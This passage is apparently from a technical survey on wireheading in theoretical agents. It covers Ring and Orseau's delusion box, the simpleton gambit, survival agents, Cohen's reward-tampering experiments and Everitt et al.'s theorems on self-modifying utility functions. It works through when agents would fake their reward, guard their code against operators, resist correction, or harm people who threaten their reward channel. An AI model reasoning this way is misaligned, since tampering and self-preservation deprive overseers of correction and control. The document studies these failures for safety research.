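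$$v_t(h) = w(t, |h|)\,u(h) + \max_a v_t(ha), \qquad v_t(ha) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao).$$

Here $|h|$ is the length of the history, $u(h)$ is its utility, and $w(t,k)$ is the weight that the agent at time $t$ puts on utility at step $k$. The right-hand formula averages over the observations that might follow action $a$. The rule sets no limit on computation, and Ring and Orseau do not assume that any computer could run it.

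| Agent | Utility of a history | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each at half the weight of the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
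| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | Only the step $m$ steps ahead |

In the last utility, $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environments that fit the history so far. Every observation rules out the environments that would have produced something else, so $\rho(h)$ falls as the agent learns. An agent that tries to minimize $\rho(h)$ therefore looks for observations that will rule out a lot of this weight.

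Ring and Orseau make a numbered statement about each agent and support it with what they call "arguments", reserving "proofs" for more rigorous work. Hibbard (2011) also remarks in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments use formal notation but are not complete proofs.

### How sure a reward-seeking agent has to be

According to Statement 1, the reward-seeking agent will use the box, because it can program the box to output the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Only doubt about whether the box exists could keep it from doing so.

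Let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward per step that the agent expects without using the box. If a box exists, using it earns 1 a step. If none exists, the attempt earns at least 0. The value per step of trying to use the box is therefore at least

$$v_{\text{yes}} \geq P(DB) \cdot 1.$$

An agent that leaves the box alone earns $\bar{r}$ if there is a box, and at most 1 if there isn't:

$$v_{\text{no}} \leq P(DB)\,\bar{r} + (1 - P(DB)) \cdot 1 = 1 - P(DB)(1 - \bar{r}).$$

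The agent is sure to prefer the box once the lower bound on $v_{\text{yes}}$ exceeds the upper bound on $v_{\text{no}}$, which happens when

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}.$$

The threshold is $1/1.5$, or about 0.67, for $\bar{r} = 0.5$ and $1/1.1$, or about 0.91, for $\bar{r} = 0.9$. An agent that does well by honest work has less to gain from the box and more to lose if there isn't one, so it has to be surer that the box exists.

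These thresholds are conservative because they are derived by assuming that trying to use a nonexistent box earns nothing, while honest work in a world without a box earns the maximum. If honest work instead earns $\bar{r}$ whether or not there is a box, then $v_{\text{no}} = \bar{r}$, and the agent prefers the box as soon as $P(DB) > \bar{r}$. This calculation is not in the paper. It gives thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 for the same two agents. Ring and Orseau allow for this by saying that the agent uses the box "no later than" their threshold.

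Statement 1 covers only agents that have explored enough. Hibbard notes that an exploring agent can push $P(DB)$ arbitrarily close to 1, but an agent that settles early into a routine may never try the actions that would reveal a box.

The name "delusion box" is slightly misleading for this agent, because the agent doesn't need to fool itself about anything. It can overwrite the reward and let the rest of the observation through, so it still sees the terrain and knows that its tank is empty. Ring and Orseau compare the agent to a drug user who can still reason and take in information from the world.

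### Forged goals and easy predictions

The goal-seeking agent has to give up more, because its goal is a condition on its observations alone, such as "the camera shows a full tank". To satisfy that condition falsely, it must replace the observations it would otherwise have received.

Statement 2 is that it will do so. Let $n$ be the length of the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal, and $l$ the number of steps that it takes to reach the goal by honest means. The weight on utility halves with every step, so the box is worth at least $P(DB) \cdot 2^{-n}$ and honest work at most $2^{-l}$. The agent uses the box no later than when

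$$P(DB) > 2^{\,n-l}.$$

Suppose that forging a picture of a full tank takes one step and driving to a depot takes eight. The threshold is then $2^{-7}$, less than 1%, so the agent will try the box even if it is 99% sure that the box isn't there. The threshold is this low mostly because Ring and Orseau chose a steep discount. With a gentler one, the agent would need to be more confident that the box exists. If driving to the depot takes no longer than the forgery, the threshold is 1 and the argument gives the agent no reason to forge the picture.

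The prediction-seeking agent, the subject of Statement 3, uses the box to make its inputs easy to predict. A good predictor makes roughly $-\log \rho(q)$ errors before it has learned an environment $q$, because each error rules out at least half of the remaining candidates. Simpler environments have higher prior weight, so they take fewer errors to learn. Suppose (with invented numbers) that all the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of $2^{-10}$, and that the true environment, which is one of them, has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. The agent then needs about 10 errors to become convinced that there is a box, but about 1,000 to learn the true environment.

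Once environments with a box hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output something predictable, such as a row of zeros. From then on, the agent predicts every input correctly and learns nothing more about the world.

### The agent that prefers true inputs

The same reasoning gives the opposite result for the knowledge-seeking agent, which Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 4 will not consistently use the box. If the box runs a program that ignores the inner environment, every environment with a box returns the same output, so the agent cannot use that output to tell them apart. With the numbers above, $\rho(h)$ can never fall below $2^{-10}$ while such a program is running, whereas true observations can lower it towards $2^{-1000}$. The agent prefers a lower $\rho(h)$, so it lets the true observations through.

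The word "consistently" allows for some use of the box. The agent may well switch it on for a few steps to learn what it does, since that is also knowledge.

Statement 4 is strictly about an agent that already knows which environment it is in and only acts as if it were learning. Ring and Orseau expect the real learner to behave similarly. Orseau supports this expectation in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), where he proves that for a class of weightings $w$ the learning agent's performance approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) states that this result covers deterministic computable environments.

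Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the argument relies on the box being unable to generate random observations. Suppose the box could read a noisy resistor and show the agent eight random bits at every step, while the inner environment supplied only three bits of surprise. After ten steps, the noise would have cut $\rho(h)$ by a factor of $2^{80}$, while honest observation would have cut it by a factor of $2^{30}$. An agent with utility $-\rho(h)$ would therefore choose to observe the noise.

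Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this with an agent that values information gain, which is how much an observation changes its beliefs about which environment it is in. Once the agent is convinced that the bits are random, further bits don't change those beliefs, so they have no value to it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the old and new definitions coincide in deterministic environments, so the fix keeps the correct part of Statement 4.

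Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designers intended when it has a delusion box. They have a good argument that it would stay honest. Corrupting its inputs would deprive it of the knowledge it values, so nobody has to guard its input channel.

Orseau presents the knowledge-seeking agent as one that needs no teacher and aims to explore its whole world. A robot meant to find fuel, if given this utility, would look for fuel only as far as it needed fuel to keep exploring, and it might take a depot apart to see what was inside. Hibbard objects that the agent's utility function and its weighting of the future are too specialised for the agents people will want to build, and he proposes computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead.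 He also warns that knowledge-seeking agents can still cause harmful side effects in pursuing their goal. More sensors, more computing power and access to other people's secrets would all help such an agent learn.

Adding the two utilities together, so that the agent values both reward and knowledge, would not stop it from using the delusion box. Ring and Orseau do not consider this combination, but it would fail in their model because the box can overwrite the reward and pass everything else through. The agent would collect a fake reward of 1 at every step and go on exploring with its other senses intact, losing only what the true reward would have taught it. A reward number carries little information, so valuing knowledge would give the agent little reason to leave the reward unaltered.

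### What the footnote on Gödel machines leaves open

Ring and Orseau address Gödel machines in a single sentence, citing Schmidhuber's 2009 paper on the design. They write that the machine "would not prevent the agent from using the DB" (delusion box), a claim that depends on their argument for Statement 1.

On one reading, the remark is true almost by definition. In this part of the paper, using the box is an ordinary action and the agent never changes its own code. A Gödel machine needs proofs only for rewrites, so if its designers install an ordinary reinforcement learner as its initial policy and the learner discovers a box, it can start using the box without a proof. The proof searcher would not stop it either, since under equation (1) a rewrite that gave up the fake reward would lower utility.

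Statement 1 does not establish the stronger reading, that a machine whose policy is honest would itself prove that it should switch to the box. It compares using the box with never using it, whereas inequality (2) also accounts for using the box one step later. Statement 1 also assumes a high $P(DB)$ and an agent with unlimited computing power, whereas a Gödel machine has to find its proof in time. The remark might also hold for only some utility encodings. If the machine's utility were $-\rho(h)$, its axioms were true and the box could not produce randomness, it would have no valid proof in favour of blinding itself while it could still learn more from the world.

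### From believing in the box to proving that it works

To connect the box to the machine, we can let the output $y$ carry both the robot's control signals and the box's program, and let the box's output arrive in $x$. The reward axiom from the last section needs no change, because the box is outside the computer and its output is an external input like any other.

The agent's belief becomes a statement in the machine's proofs. Suppose the axioms assign weights to the possible environments, and let $p$ be the combined weight of those that contain a box, given the inputs recorded so far. Schmidhuber's axioms include probability theory, so "$p$ is at least 0.95" can be a line in a proof. The machine only has to prove that the box is probable enough, not that it exists.

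How probable is enough? The following calculation is not in either paper. Take the earlier figures of 1,000 remaining steps and an average of 0.6 a step for honest work. Ring and Orseau's threshold would be $1/(2 - 0.6)$, or about 0.71. Now apply their bounds to inequality (2). Switching to the box at once is worth at least $1{,}000p$. If there is a box, the unchanged machine could start to use it one step later, for up to $0.6 + 999 = 999.6$. If there is none, the bounds allow it up to 1,000. Waiting is therefore worth at most

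$$999.6p + 1{,}000(1-p) = 1{,}000 - 0.4p.$$

The left side is certain to be larger only if $p$ exceeds $1{,}000/1{,}000.4$, or about 0.9996. The threshold is this high because acting now instead of one step later gains only 0.4 in a world with a box and could lose 1,000 in a world without one.

So a proof searcher that copied Ring and Orseau's argument would nearly always fail. A cleverer rewrite does far better. Suppose the switchprog installs a policy that sends the program to the box, looks at the next input, and goes back to honest work if the bits do not read 11. If there is no box, the machine loses one step's reward and nothing else. Suppose the axioms also imply that honest work averages at most 0.6 a step in every environment, that it gives no clue about whether there is a box, and that there is no other way to tamper. The rewrite is then worth

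$$1{,}000p + 0.6 \times 999\,(1-p).$$

Trying the box one step later is always worth $0.4p$ less than this. Never trying it is worth 600, which is less than the rewrite is worth if $p$ is above about 0.0015.

| Comparison | Probability of a box that the argument needs |
|---|---|
| Ring and Orseau's threshold | 0.71 |
| Inequality (2) with their bounds | 0.9996 |
| Inequality (2) with a one-step trial | 0.0015 |

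So the stronger reading of the footnote can be true for a machine with weighted environments, even when the box is unlikely, if the machine can prove that a failed attempt loses little reward.

As in the example of the cable and the breaker, a proof that has to cover every environment in $M$ fails if even one of them lacks a box, because the trial there leaves the machine with 599.4 instead of 600. Exploration may not help, because even a high $P(DB)$ is not certainty, and a large enough $M$ will contain environments that behaved in the past as if they had a box but will not do so again.

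### Finding the box by experiment

A one-step trial is an experiment on the reward channel. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that advanced agents would have good reason to run such experiments. The paper considers an agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. If its designers send a large reward to signal that something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

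In the podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, from Hear This Idea, Cohen gives the example of a display that correctly shows, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards either by the number on the display or by the number the camera sees. The two have always been equal, so both explanations fit all of the data.

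The agent can tell the two explanations apart by holding a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. The paper serves as a simple delusion box. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which rules out the explanation the designers had in mind. Under the remaining explanation, the best plan is to control what the camera sees.

Four of Cohen's assumptions together imply that the agent will run the experiment. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. It does not start out regarding the intended explanation as vastly more plausible than the other. Finally, it loses little by running the experiment. Cohen does not treat all of these as inevitable, and says he has designed an agent that violates the planning assumption. He also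 expects a chess program to violate the plausibility assumption, because "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth, and it is hard to see how moving pawns could test that theory.

His example of a test not worth running fits the arithmetic of the one-step trial. If one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and the agent cares only about its next five rewards, he says, it shouldn't bother. In general, with $N$ steps left and honest work that earns $h$ a step, the trial beats never trying when

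$$N > \frac{h(1-p)}{p(1-h)}.$$

For $h = 0.6$ and five remaining steps, the trial is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 0.23. If $p$ is one in a billion, it becomes worthwhile once about 1.5 billion steps remain. A very long-lived machine would therefore have reason to test even far-fetched ideas about its inputs, provided a failed test wastes only one step.

One of the interviewers suggests putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replies that the designers would need some signal for this, such as a button. The agent could then explain its reward by what the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. This explanation is a little more complicated than the earlier one but still fits everything the agent has observed. Cohen leaves open whether enough such complications could make the agent dismiss the unwanted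 explanation, and he would like to see people try.

A Gödel machine with equation (1) would learn less from the piece of paper. Its utility axiom already identifies reward with a number in its own memory, so the ambiguity between the display and the camera does not arise, and the machine would learn nothing new about its goal. It would learn only that something in its surroundings can control $x$, which raises $p$.

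This difference also affects the best-known reply to Cohen and his colleagues. Hear This Idea reports that some people doubt advanced reinforcement learners would mainly pursue reward in practice. Training strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, so it might produce an agent that seeks fuel rather than the reward signal that used to follow finding it. This is a serious objection to applying the argument to trained systems, whose goals nobody wrote down, but it doesn't apply to a Gödel machine with equation (1), because its designers wrote the sum of future rewards into its utility axiom.

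## Rewrites that end the agent's reasoning: the simpleton gambit and survival agents

The tampering policy in the worked proof holds one signal steady for 980 steps, which does not require a proof searcher. After rewriting itself to follow this policy, the agent might delete everything that lets it reason, or it might reason harder than before to protect its faked reward. Ring and Orseau described both outcomes in two 2011 papers, one of which is the delusion-box paper.

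### The simpleton gambit

The companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), studies agents that can rewrite their own code in an environment that can read the code but not change it. It introduces a thought experiment called the simpleton gambit, which LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* defines as a situation in which the agent can get the most reward only by modifying itself so that it can never again do anything except some default action.

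The gambit works only because the environment can read the agent's code and base the reward on it. Otherwise the agent could keep its reasoning, output the default action at every step and collect the same reward. Hibbard proves more generally that an agent that changes its program only for a strict gain will never change it, because its present program can already choose whatever actions would bring the most utility. His proof assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the program, so it does not cover the gambit.

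A utility-maximising agent accepts the gambit, according to LessWrong. With the invented figures used earlier, honest work brings a total reward of 600 over 1,000 steps, while a simpleton that receives the maximum reward of 1 on every step gets 1,000. The agent loses its ability to reason, but under equation (1), that ability has value only through the reward it produces.

Yampolskiy, summarising the companion paper, reports that goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents will modify their code under pressure from the environment, but an agent whose only aim is to preserve its original code will not. Although the knowledge-seeking agent declined the delusion box, its utility function suggests why it would modify itself here. That function, $-\rho(h)$, measures how many environments the history rules out, whether or not the program that receives the history can understand it. The agent therefore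 has a reason to become a simpleton if a simpleton would receive more informative observations than a reasoning agent could ever obtain.

### Accepting on a mistaken belief

An agent that accepts a fake gambit ends up with very little, because it can no longer act to get anything else. Suppose the agent gives the offer a probability $p$ of being real, and a simpleton earns nothing if it isn't. Accepting is worth $1{,}000p$ and honest work is worth 600, so the agent accepts if $p$ is above 0.6. The one-step trial of the delusion box was worthwhile at a probability of only 0.0015, because that policy returned to honest work if the box did nothing. A simpleton can't return to honest work, and a program with a hidden way to do so would not qualify as a simpleton.

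Inequality (2) gives a Gödel machine some protection here. Suppose $p$ is 0.9, and that the unchanged machine would next run an unpaid test, 10 steps long, that reveals whether the offer is real. Accepting at once is worth 900. Testing first is worth

$$0.9 \times 990 + 0.1 \times 594 = 950.4,$$

so a machine with true axioms cannot prove that it should accept yet. It could do so only if $p$ were above about 0.983. If no test is available, though, the machine accepts at 0.9, and one time in ten it spends the rest of its life repeating a useless action.

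An agent can also misjudge what it will be able to do after the change. In a grid world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent earns 50 for reaching a gold coin and can drink whisky first for an extra 5, but drinking modifies the agent. If it assumes that it will still walk straight to the coin, it expects a total of 55. Off-policy learning algorithms are prone to this error because they can value an action as if the agent will act optimally afterwards. On-policy algorithms learn from what the agent actually does next, including what it does after drinking.

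The left side of inequality (2) resembles the on-policy estimate in this respect because it is the utility of running the switchprog and then whatever program the switchprog installs. So a Gödel machine with true axioms takes into account that it will be a simpleton afterwards, though it can still have bad luck with the offer.

### Becoming dumb to save time

In the simpleton gambit, the environment rewards the agent for the change itself. Schmidhuber's machine can gain by deleting its proof searcher even without such a reward. He writes that in some environments "reward is maximized by becoming dumb". His example is a task in which the machine must repeat one rewarding action as quickly as possible, so proof search takes processor cycles away from the action.

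Suppose a machine has 1,000 cycles left and divides them equally between searching for proofs and pressing a lever, which gives a reward of 1 per press. It will earn 500. If it can instead delete its proof searcher in 10 cycles and press the lever on every remaining cycle, it will earn 990.

Deleting the searcher can save less after tampering. If a signal generator holds the input bits at 11, the reward arrives at the same rate however busy the processor is, and the searcher reduces the reward only by what the reward axioms deduct for computing. If they deduct nothing, keeping the searcher and deleting it have equal value. The relaxed target theorem then permits the deletion, but the strict one doesn't. Hibbard points out that Orseau and Ring have their agents switch to whichever program has the highest value but don't say what happens in a tie. He adopts the strict rule, reasoning that a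 change that gains nothing isn't worth the effort.

Schmidhuber does not expect machines to abandon proof search often. He thinks that in many cases they will only speed up parts of the searcher or change the order in which it generates proofs. That expectation is reasonable for a machine that still has something to find out, but a machine that has successfully tampered with its reward may have nothing left to find out. He also answers the worry that later self-changes might be destructive. He says the machine makes a change only if it is provably useful for all the self-changes that follow from it. Deleting the searcher passes this test easily, because no proof-based self-changes follow.

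A real program, Eurisko, stopped working in a similar way. Douglas Lenat developed it in the late 1970s to look for discoveries by changing its own heuristics and goals. Lenat, whom Yampolskiy quotes, would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making new discoveries, and had then met its new goal by doing nothing. Eurisko did not have to prove anything before changing itself. Inequality (2) would probably have blocked this change, since the old rules would have scored an idle night poorly.

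### Code that the environment can rewrite

The second half of the delusion-box paper leads to the opposite outcome. There, Ring and Orseau let the environment write the agent's code as well as read it. The inner environment stores the code, and an infinitely fast oracle outside that environment runs it. Each action has three parts, $a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t, c'_t \rangle$: a program for the box, an action in the inner environment, and the code that the agent proposes to run next. The environment returns $o_t = \langle o''_t, c_t \rangle$, an observation and the code that will actually run, which may differ from the proposed code.

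The agent values an action by

$$v_t(h,a) = \sum_{o = \langle o'', c \rangle} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t(h', c(h'))\,\big], \qquad h' = hao.$$

Under the earlier rule, the agent assumed that it would pick the best action at every future step. This rule uses $c(h')$, the action that the returned code will pick, so the agent foresees that it will act like a simpleton if the environment turns it into one. Ring and Orseau call such agents mortal because a change to the code can leave an agent that no longer pursues the original utility.

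A survival agent has a utility of 1 at each step where its code $c_t$ is still its original code $c_0$, and 0 otherwise, and it weights the next $m$ steps equally. It would refuse the simpleton gambit however much reward the gambit offered, since its utility doesn't depend on reward. It would also refuse real improvements to its code. A Gödel machine with this utility could justify a rewrite only if the change were temporary and gained more steps with the original code than it lost.

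Statement 5 is that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. Ring and Orseau construct one, $q_A$, that leaves the agent's code intact if the agent chooses action 1 but deletes the code for one step if the agent chooses action 0. Once the agent considers $q_A$ likely enough, it never tries action 0 again.

For example, suppose the agent gives $q_A$ a probability of 0.98, and in the remaining cases action 0 would teach it something that saves 20 steps of survival. On average, trying action 0 would lose the agent 0.98 steps and gain it only 0.4. Action 1 never produces evidence against $q_A$, so the agent keeps its belief even if action 0 has since become safe. An agent that cares only about survival can therefore miss information that would have helped it survive.

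### Why a reward-seeker with a delusion box guards its code

Ring and Orseau's main result about survival is Statement 6. Under certain conditions, the optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. They assume that the only program that can replace the agent is a simpleton, $A_0$, that always takes the same action and makes the box output zeros. The argument has two halves:

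1. If the original code is running, the reward is 1. An optimal agent programs the box to output 1 at every step, so one that received less would not be optimal.
2. If the reward is 1, the original code is running. The only alternative is $A_0$, and $A_0$ receives 0.

So the reward is 1 exactly when the original code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. The argument uses the code from the previous step, whereas the definition uses the current one, but this makes little difference over a long horizon. Since the agent can always get this reward by using the box, it only has to plan to stay able to use it.

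The equivalence depends on several assumptions, some of them in Statement 6 and others in the model behind it.

| Assumption | What could change without it |
|---|---|
| The agent's own code and $A_0$ are the only possible programs | Another program might also keep the reward at 1 |
| $A_0$ receives no reward | The agent would have less reason to resist becoming $A_0$ |
| The agent can fake its reward and still see the true reward as information | Faking the reward might hide signs of danger |
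| The agent already knows its environment | It might never find the box, or might misjudge the threats |
| The box works reliably and the inner environment cannot access its program | The agent would have to protect the box as well as its code |
| Running the code takes no time | The agent might gain by deleting some of its reasoning |

Ring and Orseau extend the special case, saying that real-world reward-seekers with a delusion box can behave precisely like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". The first assumption makes that doubtful. If the agent could also become a third program, a different simpleton that only tells the box to output 1, that program would receive full reward without being the original agent, and the second half of the argument would fail. If nothing threatened the box, a reward-seeker would be indifferent between staying as it is and becoming this program,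 and would prefer the change if thinking carried any penalty. A survival agent would still refuse. So Statement 6 gives a good reason to expect a tampering agent to resist changes that would stop its reward, but not every change.

### Goals, predictions and knowledge under threat

A goal-seeking agent has a harder choice because it must replace its observations to fake its goal, and it may need those observations to stay alive. Ring and Orseau expect it either to pursue the goal honestly or to find a safe state and use the box there. It might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

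The prediction-seeking agent faces a "cruel dilemma" because it has to learn about the world to live longer, but learning means making prediction errors. The paper argues that, in a special case like that of Statement 6, the optimal prediction-seeking agent behaves similarly to a survival agent. The paper's conclusion that all three box-using agents become "mere survival agents" is stronger than its discussion supports, particularly for the goal-seeker.

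Ring and Orseau's Statement 7 is that the knowledge-seeking agent cannot be reduced to a survival agent. They argue this using a simpler, related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever an input differs from its prediction. If a modified agent receives only predictable zeros, the agent must keep its code intact to be surprised. But that isn't enough to guarantee surprise, so it must also look for things it does not expect. It protects its code in order to learn, and the threat of modification makes it more cautious.

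### How long the faked reward keeps arriving

Whether a reward-seeking machine shuts down its reasoning or keeps it depends mainly on whether the faked reward will keep arriving without further defence. The following calculation is not in any of these papers. Suppose that a machine has tampered successfully, with $N$ steps left, and that on each step there is a probability $\lambda$ that something ends the reward for good. A fixed routine that does nothing about this can expect about $N - \lambda N^2/2$, if $\lambda N$ is small. A machine that keeps reasoning and prevents every interruption, at a cost of $c$ per step, gets $(1-c)N$. Reasoning is worth keeping if

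$$\lambda > \frac{2c}{N}, \text{ approximately.}$$

If 980 steps are left and reasoning reduces the reward by 0.01 a step, the threshold for $\lambda$ is about one in 49,000. If nothing threatens the reward, the fixed routine earns 980 and the reasoning machine 970.2. If $\lambda$ is one in 10,000, the fixed routine earns only about 933.5. With a million steps left, the threshold falls to one in 50 million, so a long-lived machine has reason to guard against very small risks.

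The threats must also be ones that a fixed routine can't handle. A machine could install a simple program that reconnects the cable whenever it comes loose and then delete its proof searcher. That would work against vibration but probably not against operators who try something different each time. Yampolskiy's list of dangers includes a machine that kills people to protect its reward channel. This calculation gives a machine a motive to do so if people are the main threat to its reward and it has no easier way to stop them.

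The fuel-hunting robot has another reason to keep going, because its life ends when the tank is empty, even if it has spliced a false signal into the meter's cable. It can park for a while, but before its fuel runs out it has to look for depots, as its designers wanted, while also making sure that nobody repairs the cable.

The need for a proof makes the machine more likely to keep its searcher. Before deleting it, the machine has to prove that the remaining threats are too small to matter for the rest of its life. The worked proof already contained a premise of this kind, a lower bound on the chance that the bits would stay at 11 until step 1,000. A machine that could prove only that it would be able to repair the cable when necessary would lack such a premise, so it could not prove that deleting the searcher was safe.

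## A chess agent that can overwrite its own utility function

The agents in the last section rewrote or guarded their programs, but each judged the change by a fixed utility function. An agent with access to its own code could also replace that function with one easier to satisfy. Whether it would depends on how it values its own future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues compare three ways of valuing the future. An agent using one of them will refuse to replace its utility function but will still accept a faked reward signal. Of the three, this is the closest to how a Gödel machine values its future.

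### A bug in the text interface

The example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by submitting strings such as "Knight F3". In return it receives a description of the game and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its move was legal and whether either player has just won. The agent's initial utility function, $u_1$, returns the latest reward. The designers expect the agent to earn reward by finding good moves, but it discovers that a bug in the interface also lets it submit `setAgentUtility("return 1")`. This command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

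As an example with invented numbers, suppose the agent discounts the future by a factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, so a steady reward of $r$ per step is worth $r/(1 - 0.99) = 100r$. Honest play earns an average of 0.6 per step and is worth 60. After the overwrite, the agent has no reason to prefer a winning move to a losing one, so suppose its actual reward falls to 0.1 per step, which is worth 10. All these values are counted from the step after the overwrite.

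The new utility function assigns a value of 100 to the future after the overwrite, while the old one assigns it 10. The agent's choice depends on which function it uses to evaluate that future.

### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that the best way to maximise a utility function is to keep maximising it rather than another one. For example, a book-loving agent that acquired the goal of burning books would then work against what it now values. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) applies this to a chess robot, which would resist being made to value checkers as well because it would then play less chess.

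Omohundro allows three exceptions, which all arise because a physical system must store its utility function. A system might have a utility function that refers to its own stored form, such as one that measures how long the stored function is zero. A system short of memory might delete parts of the function that it never expects to use. And a system in a conflict might add a preference for retaliating even when doing so harms itself, then show the new function to its opponent as a deterrent.

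The argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goals and foresees how it would act if those goals changed. Everitt, Filan and colleagues define both assumptions formally and prove what happens when either is missing.

### Histories with the self-modifications struck out

In the model, each action includes a choice of the next utility function, and the agent can make any modification at any step without penalty. This overstates what real agents can do, but it means that a proof that an agent declines to modify itself is more convincing.

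For any history $h$, let $\check{h}$ be the same history without the self-modifications, so that it contains only moves and percepts. Under the model's assumption of modification-independence, every utility function and the agent's beliefs about what it will perceive next depend only on $\check{h}$. Two games with the same moves and replies therefore have the same utility under any given utility function, regardless of how the agent changed its own code.

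For utility functions, the assumption means that the designers have not penalised self-modification. A penalty would be an easy safeguard, but it would also discourage useful changes, such as making the code faster, and one that exempted only useful changes might be hard to write.

Applied to beliefs, the assumption means that the environment cannot react to the agent's code. This rules out the simpleton gambit and Omohundro's deterrent, which works only if an opponent can see the new utility function. His other two exceptions also fall outside the model, because utility cannot refer to the stored function and storing it uses no resources.

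### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

An agent at time $t$ has to value actions at some later step $k$ too. Let $h$ be the history before step $k$, and $h'$ the history after the agent has taken action $a_k$ and received percept $e_k$. Write $Q$ for the value of an action and $V^{\pi}(h)$ for the value of following policy $\pi$ from $h$. The three kinds of agent use these formulas:

$$\text{Hedonistic:}\quad Q^{\text{he},\pi}(ha_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{k+1}(\check{h}') + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\big]$$

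$$\text{Ignorant:}\quad Q_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(ha_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(\check{h}') + \gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$\text{Realistic:}\quad Q_t^{\text{re}}(ha_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(\check{h}') + \gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{k+1}}(h')\big]$$

The hedonistic agent scores each step with $u_{k+1}$, the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents score every step with $u_t$, their current utility function. The ignorant agent assumes that its current policy $\pi$ will choose its later actions, whereas the realistic agent predicts them with $\pi_{k+1}$, the policy that its action installs.

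| Agent | Function that scores later steps | Policy expected to act later | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of the overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one installed by then | The current one | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The current one | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one installed by then | 60 | 10 |

### Overwriting on purpose and by accident

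Theorem 14 covers the hedonistic agent. Let $u'$ be the function that returns 1 for every history, and let $\pi'$ be a policy that attaches $u'$ to every action. Then $\pi'$ is optimal, whatever moves it makes:

$$V^{\text{he},\pi}(h) \leq V^{\text{he},\pi'}(h) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and history } h.$$

No utility function in the model returns more than 1 per step, so no policy can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 in the example. The policy $\pi'$ scores every later step at 1 and so reaches that limit.

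The theorem also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later actions. Such an agent would predict that it was about to start losing at chess, but also that it would score its losses as 1.

It is less clear what the agent does next. In the worst case that Everitt, Filan and colleagues describe, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its deluded score, and in a milder case it doesn't mind being shut down. They don't settle which conditions lead to each outcome. In the example, restoring the old utility function would lower the agent's value from 100 to 60, so an agent that foresaw this would have a reason to prevent it.

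Theorem 15 covers the ignorant agent. Take two policies that make the same moves but differ in one self-modification. The first policy leaves the code alone, say, and the second installs a program that resigns every game. The ignorant agent gives both the same value. Once the modifications are struck out, the two histories are identical, and the agent's beliefs and utility depend only on what remains. Its predicted moves are identical too, because it expects its current policy to stay in charge. (The theorem also requires that the policies themselves take no account of past modifications.)

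So an optimal ignorant agent has no reason to either install or avoid the resigning program, and its choice depends on how it breaks ties. Designers can easily build such an agent by assuming that its actions affect only the outside world. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) relates both failures to common learning algorithms. Model-free agents, which learn the value of actions without predicting what will happen, do not judge future scenarios by their current utility function. Off-policy agents such as Q-learners fail to predict how a modification will change their later behaviour, which is the error behind the whisky-drinking example in the last section.

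### Why a realistic agent refuses

Theorem 16 concerns a realistic agent whose initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by its own value function. Suppose that its beliefs and $u_1$ are modification-independent. Then at every step $t$, after any percepts and the actions that the agent has actually chosen,

$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_1(h)).$$

Here $\pi_t$ is whatever policy the agent has installed by step $t$. The equation means that this policy's choice is as good as the original policy's, as measured by the original utility function.

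The proof is by induction. At the first step the installed policy is $\pi_1$, which is optimal by assumption. Suppose that $\pi_t$ chooses optimally, and that its choice would install a successor that acts badly after some percept $e'$. After every other percept the successor does no better than $\pi_1$ would, and after $e'$ it does worse. The agent assigns every percept a positive probability, so installing this successor has a lower expected value than making the same move and installing $\pi_1$. This contradicts the assumption that $\pi_t$ chooses optimally. Every successor on the path must therefore choose optimally.

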